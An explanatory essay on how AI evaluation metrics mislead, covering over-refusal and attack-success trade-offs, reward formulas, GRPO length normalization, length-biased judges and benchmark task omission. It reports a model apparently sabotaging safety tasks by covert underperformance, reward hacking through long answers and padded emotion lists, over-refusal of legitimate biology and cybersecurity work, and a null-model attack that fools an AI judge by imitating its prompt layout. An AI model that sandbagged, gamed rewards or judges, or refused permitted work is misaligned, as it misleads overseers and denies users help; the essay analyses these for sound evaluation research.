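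Developers now look at both kinds of error. Anthropic discusses them in its system cards, its published reports on each model's tests. On cybersecurity requests in its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more, meaning it rejects more legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that its larger model Opus 5 did better on general requests, keeping a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests with an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are often conflicting goals, but a model that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart can do well on both.

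### What extra safety can cost

Pang and colleagues trained several small models to resist harmful requests. Their baseline training set mixed ordinary conversations with refusals. In their own method, most examples were answers in the voice of a fictional character with good values, and a small share were refusals. They also made a smaller version of each training set, with the same refusals but fewer other examples. The table shows results for Gemma2-2B, whose attack success rate was 73.6% before training. Attack success is averaged over five test sets, and the last column is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered in full.

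| Training set | Attack success | Safe prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, smaller | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| Baseline, larger | 7.7% | 24.4% |
| Character, smaller | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| Character, larger | 1.8% | 42.0% |

The smaller character set gave both the lowest attack success rate and the lowest share of full answers. It prevented about one more successful attack per hundred than the larger set, but the model fully answered only 24 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 105 for the larger set. A developer who looked only at attack success rates would still choose the smaller set.

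Pang and colleagues say the untrained models already complied with most harmless requests but give no figures, so the total drop in compliance caused by the training is unknown. The trade-off also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller baseline set did slightly worse than the larger one on attack success and slightly better on full answers.

Aravindan and colleagues found a similar trade-off without any training. They used steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers (a vector) to a model's internal state while it writes. A vector meant to encourage refusals lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on 320 harmful prompts from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also lowered the share of 318 harmless prompts that the model answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. The model complied with 59 fewer harmful requests and fully answered 57 fewer harmless ones.

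### Averaging the two rates

The simplest repair is to measure refusals on harmful and harmless prompts separately and combine them. If $R_h$ is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses and $R_b$ the percentage of harmless (benign) ones, the balanced score is

$$S = \frac{R_h + (100 - R_b)}{2}.$$

A model scores 50 if it refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses at random at any rate, because $R_h$ and $R_b$ are then equal and cancel out. The score rises only when refusals of harmful prompts increase by more percentage points than refusals of harmless ones.

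Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, used this score to check their results. They compared 11 ways of merging several trained models into one, and their main safety score was the refusal rate on 749 harmful prompts. They then added 940 harmless prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, one method had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts, at 66.6%, compared with 59.1% for the next highest. But it also refused 19.3% of the harmless prompts, far more than any other method, and its balanced score of 73.6 tied for the lowest of the 11. These figures are averages over three runs that differed widely, so the method may sometimes do better.

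A method with a high refusal rate can also rank well after the correction. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jeong and colleagues' own method refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts, the highest average rate of the 11 methods, but it also refused 75.6% of the harmful ones. Its balanced score of 79.6 was among the best. Replacing the plain refusal rate with this score moved the method only from first to second in their overall ranking, which also covers mathematics, programming and other skills.

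The balanced score depends on what counts as a refusal. Aravindan and colleagues' graders separated full answers to harmless prompts from safe partial ones. The next table shows the balanced score for Qwen2.5-7B with partial answers counted as refusals and with them counted as answers, using one minus attack success as the refusal rate on harmful prompts. The third row shows the method Aravindan and colleagues propose, which adjusts the vector to affect harmless requests less.

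| Version | Attack success | Score, full answers only | Score, partial answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 61.9 | 81.4 |
| Refusal vector | 14.1% | 62.2 | 87.2 |
| Adjusted vector | 27.5% | 66.9 | 83.4 |

If only full answers count as helpful, the adjusted vector is clearly best and the refusal vector is hardly better than no steering. If partial answers also count, the refusal vector is best. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal vector has the highest balanced score under either definition. The evidence for the adjusted vector therefore depends largely on one model and a strict definition of a helpful answer.

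Giving the two rates equal weight also determines how many wrongful refusals count as much as one harmful answer. With $N_h$ harmful and $N_b$ harmless requests, refusing one more harmful request raises the score by $50/N_h$ points, and refusing one more harmless request lowers it by $50/N_b$. One harmful answer therefore counts as much as $N_b/N_h$ wrongful refusals. This ratio is about 1.25 on Jeong and colleagues' prompts, but it would be 999 in actual use if one request in a thousand were harmful. A ratio of 999 may be too low for instructions that could kill people and too high for a rude joke, so the proper weights depend on how serious the harm is, as they do for wrong answers to factual questions.

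Some ways of combining the rates are worse than a plain average. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report the quadratic mean of a safety rate $s$ and a compliance rate $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}.$$

A model that refuses everything has $s = 1$ and $c = 0$ and scores about 0.71. A model with 0.70 on both rates is surely more useful, but it scores slightly lower. Squaring gives the higher rate more weight, which favors models with unequal rates. Using the product or the minimum of the two rates would give the model that refuses everything a score of zero.

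Kim and Kumar's training method scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for ordinary training with a reward for safe answers. The formula is less misleading at such high values, but a score of 0.930 could still mean either 93% on both rates or perfect safety with only 85% compliance. Their training does guard against total refusal, because it mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones and bases the reward for the harmless ones on how helpful the answer is.

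### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The scores discussed so far mostly treat a response as either a refusal or an answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this division causes much of the trouble. In their example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material when it was worded neutrally, but refused the same question when the wording sounded more suspicious. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

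Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response itself. In reinforcement learning, one scoring model gives the response a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, and another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets $s = 0$ and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low helpfulness score. Indirect help, such as explaining the refusal and suggesting safe alternatives, raises that score. Suppose a bare refusal gets $h = 0.1$ and a refusal with good alternatives gets $h = 0.4$. Both have $s = 1$, so their rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, while a fully detailed dangerous answer gets 0. The reward therefore encourages helpful refusals.

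Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but the product doesn't enforce that by itself. Changing a response from $(h, s)$ to $(h', s')$ raises the reward whenever

$$\frac{h'}{h} > \frac{s}{s'}.$$

A borderline response with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$ earns 0.45, more than the fully safe response that earns 0.4. A mild violation can therefore increase the product if it makes the response helpful enough to offset the lower safety score. How often this happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls near the boundary.

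To test the method, OpenAI trained two models with a setup like that of its reasoning model o4-mini. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data, but one learned when to refuse and the other learned safe completions. Each model gave four responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic on sensitive subjects, more than half of them about illicit activity. A grading model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4.

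The safe-completion model gave more safe responses to dual-use prompts and about as many to benign and malicious ones, except for a small drop on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones.

The rating scale helps to explain that last jump. A hard refusal gets 1, safety information gets 2, and concrete, appropriate alternatives get 3. A model can therefore gain a point on malicious prompts by adding safety advice to its refusals, and the training also rewarded this behaviour. The gain doesn't mean that the model gave malicious users more of what they asked for.

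Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provided a more independent check by comparing the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. They also clearly preferred the safe-completion model when they considered safety and helpfulness together.

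### Helpfulness among the safe responses

Yuan and colleagues call their automatic helpfulness measure "helpfulness given safe output". It averages over only the safe responses, because they reasonably didn't want to credit a response for being useful for something dangerous. But the number of safe responses depends on the model, so the average has a variable denominator.

Suppose a model gives 100 responses. Sixty are safe and fully helpful (rated 4), twenty are hard refusals (rated 1), and twenty are unsafe. The table shows what happens if the model changes either its refusals or its unsafe responses. The final column divides the same sum of ratings by all 100 responses, so an unsafe response counts as zero.

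| Change | Safe responses | Helpfulness given safe | Helpfulness over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 3.25 | 2.6 |
| Unsafe responses become refusals | 100 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Refusals become unsafe responses | 60 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

In the second row, the model becomes perfectly safe without giving any worse answers, but its measured helpfulness falls from 3.25 to 2.8. In the third row, it replaces every refusal with an unsafe response and reaches the maximum rating of 4.0. This is denominator shrinking, because replacing unhelpful responses with unsafe ones removes them from the denominator.

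Dividing by all the responses puts the three cases in a better order. A reader can compute the figure in the last column without a new experiment by multiplying the share of safe responses by helpfulness given safe. Yuan and colleagues report both numbers.

In this experiment, the change of denominator probably explains little of the gain in helpfulness. The two models were about equally safe on malicious prompts, where helpfulness rose most. Human comparisons, which included every response, safe or unsafe, also favored the model that scored higher on helpfulness. The small gain on dual-use prompts is less certain because the share of safe responses rose there too.

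On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The denominator is the number of unsafe responses, so a model could lower this share by adding many trivial violations. But GPT-5 also gave substantially fewer unsafe responses to these prompts than o3, so the number of moderately or highly harmful responses must have fallen by a larger proportion than the share did.

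### Poor work instead of a refusal

Refusals are easy to count because the model declines openly, but a model can also accept a task and do it badly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the AI publication Transformer quoted an OpenAI researcher who feared that the model was sabotaging safety-related tasks it didn't like. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly.

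A refusal rate would miss a model that accepts a task and does it poorly. The test would record the response as compliance, and an over-refusal test might even count it in the model's favor.

To detect a model that does less work without refusing, evaluators could give it the same kind of task under two descriptions, one neutral and one presenting the task as safety research, and count how many items it finishes from a fixed list. Suppose the model finishes 60 of 100 items under the neutral description and 45 under the safety description. Its refusal rate is 0% both times, but it finishes 25% fewer items under the safety description.

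An open refusal would be more useful to the researchers, because they could give the work to someone else. A poor result could lead them to conclude that a good idea had failed. Transformer also quotes a warning that misaligned models, meaning ones with aims their developers didn't intend, could mislead researchers who test how well models can be monitored.

Developers sometimes limit a model's help on purpose. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's system card on safeguards that make the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models. If the model still answers such a request, but less well, the answer would count as compliance in a refusal rate. Evaluators would detect the reduced help only by checking the answer's quality.

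### Small percentages of very large numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The percentage measures how common these conversations are among users, not how well the model responds. If the model responded inadequately to 1% of those people, that would be 12,000 people a week, or 0.0015% of all weekly users.

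Only a large test could rule out such a failure rate. If a model handles 1,000 independent test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 1.2 million people, that would be up to 3,600 a week. This estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones.

Averages over many subjects can also hide a decline in one of them. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported results generally similar to those of earlier models, with very low over-refusal, but also some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says that changes to the model's instructions on claude.ai largely addressed these regressions.

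Over-refusals can be just as concentrated. Interconnects also quotes Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, in which the service hands a flagged request to an older model. Up to one session in twenty could still involve a fallback, and these fall mostly on people in certain professions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist would learn little from the 95% figure.

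These results also seem to contradict Anthropic's finding of very low over-refusal, probably because the two measure different things. The system card's statement is about the model's own responses in certain policy areas. Users also encounter classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and can block them before the model's answer arrives. An over-refusal rate for the model alone doesn't count those blocks.

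*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. The cut helps biologists a great deal, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many of the removed blocks had stopped something harmful. Anthropic says the classifiers for the later Fable 5.1 will still block some benign uses because the model is more capable in cybersecurity and the company wants a wider safety margin.

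### Comparing attack success rates

Developers and researchers often cite attack success rates to show that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. Their analogy is a medical study that compares the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. The difference wouldn't show which treatment was better, no matter how many patients took part.

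The number of tries has the same effect. If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, at least one of fifty independent tries succeeds about 39% of the time. A company that reports 1% for single tries and a rival that reports 39% for the best of fifty could have equally safe models.

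A single-try rate generally can't be converted into a many-try rate, or the reverse, because the chance of a harmful answer varies between requests. Suppose two models both have a single-try rate of 10%. The first has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, whatever the request. The second always gives one to a tenth of the requests and never to the others. After fifty tries at each request, the first model will have given at least one harmful answer to about 99.5% of the requests, and the second to 10%.

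Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested 100 harmful prompts at different levels of the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The average success rate for a single try stayed about the same over most of the range, but the rates for individual prompts changed a lot. Two sets of results with the same average for one try could therefore have very different averages after many tries.

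The choice of prompts can matter even more. Pang and colleagues tested an unmodified Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found an attack success rate of 0.8% on one set of prompts and 61.5% on another. The average over five sets was 24.1%, but adding or dropping a set would change that figure without any change to the model. Aravindan and colleagues measured 32.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but they used different prompts and graders, so the smaller model's lower average doesn't show that it is safer.

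Graders make mistakes too, and they may make more of them on one model than on another. If a grader recognizes a share $a$ of the true successes and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the failures, a true rate $\alpha$ appears as

$$a\alpha + b(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10%, and the grader wrongly counts 5% of each model's failures as successes. If the grader recognizes 90% of the first model's successes but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in an unusual style, the measured rates are 13.5% and 10.5%. Testing more prompts would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't remove the false difference. For that, the evaluators would have to check samples of both models' responses by hand.

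## Answer length in training and judging

A model can also change its score by changing the length of its answers. A common training algorithm divides the signal from each answer by the answer's length, so the model controls the denominator. When people or AI judges compare answers, longer ones tend to win, so a model can inflate its score by writing more.

### Dividing the signal by the number of tokens

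Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to each of its tokens. In the original version, the algorithm averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over the $G$ answers in the group. A token in an answer with advantage $A_i$ and length $\ell_i$ therefore has the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,\ell_i}.$$

Leaving $G$ aside, a penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token on a wrong answer of 100 tokens and 0.001 per token on one of 1,000 tokens. Likewise, a right answer gets ten times as much reinforcement per token as one ten times its length.

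Dividing by length changes the update, even though the weights add up to 1 in both cases. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a penalty on the whole answer should apply in full to every token. Dividing by length instead multiplies the answer's whole update by $1/\ell_i$. Apart from GRPO's limits on the size of each step, this is the same as setting the reward for each answer to $A_i/\ell_i$, its advantage per token. A wrong answer does better on this ratio as it gets longer, since −0.001 is above −0.01, and a right answer does better as it gets shorter.

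The algorithm optimizes something slightly different from the reward the developers chose, and a plot of the reward wouldn't show the difference. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because a long wrong answer earns the same reward as a short one.

### Why wrong answers grew

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning without first showing it example answers. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may explain some of the growth.

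Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing by the spread of the rewards. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, answer length and reward rose together under both. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept getting longer. The two versions had similar accuracy on five mathematics tests, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter.

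Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Still, the algebra predicts longer wrong answers, and the other change is unlikely to have produced them by itself. The same pattern appeared with a small Llama model given extra training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, both its reward and its answer length rose, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to think at length.

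The team also used Dr. GRPO to train the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors, the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. That was a record for a model of its size at the time, but it is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by length, because many other parts of the training recipe also mattered.

The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's published formula does not. They suspect that programmers copied this practice from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text packed into blocks of a fixed length. Dividing by a fixed length is harmless, but answers in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the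 same code divides by a number that changes from answer to answer.

### Averaging over all the tokens

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed another remedy the same month. It adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a group of answers and divides by the total number of tokens, so every token in the group has equal weight. According to the paper, under the original rule a model learns too little from good long answers and is penalized too little for long answers full of gibberish and repetition.

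The table compares the rules on a group of two right answers (advantage +1) and two wrong ones (advantage −1). The first four columns of numbers show each token's weight in ten-thousandths. The third row uses a constant of 2,000 tokens, and the last row is a newer proposal.

| Rule | Right, 100 tokens | Right, 300 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Wrong, 1,200 tokens | Weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
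| Average per answer (GRPO) | 25 | 8.3 | −6.3 | −2.1 | 50% |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 80% |
| Divide by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 80% |
| Balanced | 12.5 | 12.5 | −3.1 | −3.1 | 50% |

Only the proportions within a row matter, because developers can rescale a whole row by changing the size of the training steps. GRPO's rule favors short right answers and penalizes long wrong ones lightly. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight every token in the group equally, so the wrong answers get 80% of the weight because they contain 80% of the tokens.

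DAPO and Dr. GRPO look the same within one group but differ between groups. Under DAPO, one very long answer increases the group's total token count and so reduces the weight of every other token in the group. The model can therefore still control the denominator, though less directly than under GRPO, whereas Dr. GRPO uses a constant that the model can't change. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the updates more variable.

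DAPO's results suggest that averaging over all tokens made little difference to accuracy. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one at a time, raising the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 50. The new average raised it from 41 to 42. A technique's gain can depend on when the team added it, but one point is small next to the eight points from the last technique, which replaced questions that the model always or never got right. DAPO defends the new average mainly by saying that it made training more stable and the growth in answer length healthier.

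### Does the choice still matter?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that averaging over all tokens has its own bias. Wrong answers in their training runs were systematically longer than right ones, so this averaging gave them more weight. Their balanced rule, the last row of the table above, averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in that group.

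They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems. Each cell below shows average accuracy, in percent, on six tests, first at its peak during training and then at the end.

| Model and training set | Per answer | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
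| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over all tokens suits the first model and averaging per answer suits the second. The figures support this only roughly. In the first row, the all-token rule peaked higher than the per-answer rule but finished almost a point lower. The balanced rule finished first in three of the four settings, but in two of those it led by about 0.3 points. The clearest pattern is that the all-token rule lost a lot of accuracy late in training on Qwen3-1.7B.

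Their explanation for the ranking is that averaging per answer does the most damage when answer lengths vary a lot, while averaging over all tokens does the most damage when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the more variable lengths, and Qwen3-1.7B had the larger difference in length between right and wrong answers.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides separate evidence for the first half of this. When the researchers used GRPO's original rule on the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers became much longer than right ones and training was unstable. The same rule worked fine on a model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Early in training, the standard deviation of answer lengths for a single question was 1.10 times the mean on the first model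 and 0.45 times on the second. Dividing by length gives answers to the same question very different weights when some are very short and others very long.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bias. Liu and colleagues derive the update from the goal of maximizing expected reward, and the result does not divide by answer length. By that standard, a long wrong answer should have more total weight because it contains more tokens whose probabilities need to change. Huang and colleagues treat this extra weight as a fault. Both could be right in practice, since an update that is correct on average can still be noisy enough to spoil a training run.

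The largest comparison suggests that developers needn't worry much about which averaging method they use. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on training runs and fitted a curve to each run to estimate how fast the model improved and where its performance would level off. They compared averaging per answer, averaging over all tokens in the batch, and DAPO's version, which gives every question equal weight. DAPO's version levelled off highest, and they adopted it. But they concluded that the choice mainly affects how efficiently a model learns and doesn't move its ceiling much. By contrast, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

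Most recent open recipes have dropped the per-answer average. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch to avoid a length bias. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) does the same and describes its changes to GRPO as standard among recent open systems. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, and it drops the average because tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems, would otherwise get the weakest signal. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is an exception. It still divides by the length of each answer, although it no longer divides by the spread of rewards.

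### Putting a price on length

None of these averaging rules sets a target length for answers. Developers who want shorter answers can subtract an amount for each token, which turns the reward into a net score. DAPO does this only near the limit. There is no deduction up to 16,384 tokens, then it grows steadily until it reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1 before the deduction, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens would score 0.5. This penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41, a larger gain than the new average produced.

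Nohara and colleagues tested a penalty that applies at every length. Its reward is

$$\text{correct} - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{G}\right),$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, $\ell$ is the length and $a$ is the share of the group's answers to that question that were right. The price per token is therefore higher on easy questions. With 16 answers in a group, a question the model gets right 80% of the time has a price almost 13 times that of a question it never gets right.

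Varying $\beta$ produced models with a wide range of answer lengths. Accuracy often rose with length up to a peak, then flattened or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On the harder AIME 2025, though, accuracy kept rising over the whole range of lengths, so a penalty that suits one test may be too high for another.

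Longer answers had one advantage. When many answers to each question were sampled, the most common one was right more often as length increased, although individual answers varied more widely around it. Someone who can take a vote among dozens of answers might therefore prefer the model that writes longer ones, but someone who reads only one answer would not.

Another approach, GFPO, samples many answers and trains only on the shortest. Nohara and colleagues tried it on two models, keeping eight answers out of 16, and the models' answers ended up longer than without it. They suspect that the filter removes long wrong answers before the model can learn to avoid them. Their program averaged the lengths after the filter had removed the long answers, which is the only reason GFPO's answers appeared shorter than the baseline's early in training.

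### Judges that prefer longer answers

Outside mathematics and programming, developers mostly score answers with AI judges and with reward models, which predict people's preferences. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes length as one of the most common and best-documented ways language models exploit such scores. It cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that reward scores correlate strongly with length, and Dubois and colleagues, who observed that outputs tend to get longer after training with PPO.

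A longer answer can be more complete, so a correlation doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained models with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training, which suggests that much of the measured improvement had come from writing longer answers.

The best-known correction for answer length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval was a popular test in which GPT-4 compared a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score was the share of comparisons the model won. Dubois and colleagues showed that this score was easy to manipulate. When they asked one GPT-4 model to be more concise or more verbose, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

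Their remedy fits a statistical model to the judge's decisions. It estimates the probability that model $m$ beats the reference $b$ as

$$\sigma\big(\text{quality} + \text{length} + \text{difficulty}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The quality term is the difference between the two models, the length term depends on how much longer one answer is than the other, and the difficulty term allows for some instructions suiting one model better. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often $m$ would have won if both answers had been equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.4 inside the brackets, and its extra length contributes 0.8 of that. Without the length term the sum is −0.4, and the corrected win rate is about 40%.

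With this correction, changing the prompt produced a narrower range, from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But if a model writes longer answers because it includes things people need, the correction may score it too low.

### A constant answer that wins

The correction deals only with length, so it doesn't stop a system from exploiting a judge in other ways. Later in 2024, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction. Its corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5%, far above any real model at the time. The reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, which led GPT-4 to evaluate a made-up comparison instead of the real one.

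The null model is a deliberate attack, and anyone who read its output would notice at once. But ordinary reward models can also depend surprisingly little on the question. Xu and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, which raised average accuracy on four tests from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they deleted the problem and showed the reward model only the solutions, accuracy still reached 66.1%. The reward models' scores changed most when the researchers deleted the working and left only the final answer, so these models respond strongly to the text of a solution and not just to its result.

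The public ranking Chatbot Arena corrects for formatting as well as length. In August 2024, it introduced "style control", which adds length and formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings. Length had by far the largest effect. Some small models with long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The site, by then called LMArena, made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025. The adjustment removes an easy way to gain rating points, but it only corrects for the features included in the statistical model.

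### A reward for naming many emotions

Rewards that count matches can encourage longer answers even when no judge is involved. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a short video clip, without restricting it to a fixed set of words. The reward compared the model's list with one written by human annotators. After training, the model produced long lists full of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues call this reward hacking and explain that more words give the model more chances to match the annotators.

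The way the reward is calculated determines which extra words a model can add without lowering its score. The calculation first merges different forms of a word and then synonyms, so "happier" and "joyful" both become "happy". It then sorts the words into broad groups using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific feelings around a few basic ones. If the model names $A$ groups, the annotators name $K$, and $C$ of them match, the score is the F-score, $2C/(A+K)$. The final reward is the average of this score over five wheels.

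Suppose the annotators wrote "sad" and "afraid", which belong to different groups. A model that answers "sad" scores 2/3. Adding "sorrowful" and "unhappy" doesn't change the score, because they belong to the same group as "sad". Adding "afraid" raises the score to 1, and then adding "angry" lowers it to 0.8. Extra guesses therefore lower the score only if they add a wrong group. As with short factual questions, a new guess is worth adding if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so at a score of 68% the threshold is 34%.

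Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by a penalty when the model's list of $n$ words was longer than the annotators' list of $m$ words. The table gives the three formulas, with examples for $m = 3$, and the resulting scores on a test of 532 clips.

| Penalty | Factor for 6 words | Factor for 12 words | Test score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
| $\log m/\log n$ | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 | No |
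| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 | No |
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 | No |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point. Without reinforcement learning, the same system trained on the same data scored 62.84, so most of the gain didn't depend on the extra words. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training, and Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. Over three runs each, those two averaged 68.05 and 68.00, so they were about equally accurate.

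The middle penalty, $m/n$, is the easiest to understand. Merging synonyms had removed most of the surplus words from the denominator, and dividing by $n$ puts them back. The logarithmic penalty is usually the mildest, but if the annotators wrote only one word, $\log m$ is zero, so a model that writes two words gets no reward even if one of them is right.

The penalties didn't entirely stop the model from naming too many emotions. On four tests that involve only classifying a person's attitude as positive or negative, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than the earlier system. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming several subtle emotions where one simple word would have been enough.

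## Benchmark scores that leave tasks out

The people who run a test can also change its denominator by leaving tasks out of the score. They often have a good reason, because many tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) run on simulated computers and websites that sometimes break. But the choice can matter when two companies' scores are less than a point apart.

### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

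SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the creators of an older test called SWE-bench. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to change the code so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gave GPT-5's score as 74.9%, up from 69.1% for o3. According to a note, the scores omit 23 tasks whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". GPT-5 therefore passed about 357 of the remaining 477 tasks.

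Anyone can work out the limits of the score on the full test. If a test has $T$ tasks, the evaluator omits $m$ of them, and the model's success rate is $p$ on the rest and $r$ on the omitted ones, the full score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{T}\right)p + \frac{m}{T}\,r.$$

For GPT-5 this gives about 71.4% if all 23 tasks failed ($r = 0$) and 76.0% if all passed ($r = 1$). The range is always $m/T$ wide, or 4.6 points here.

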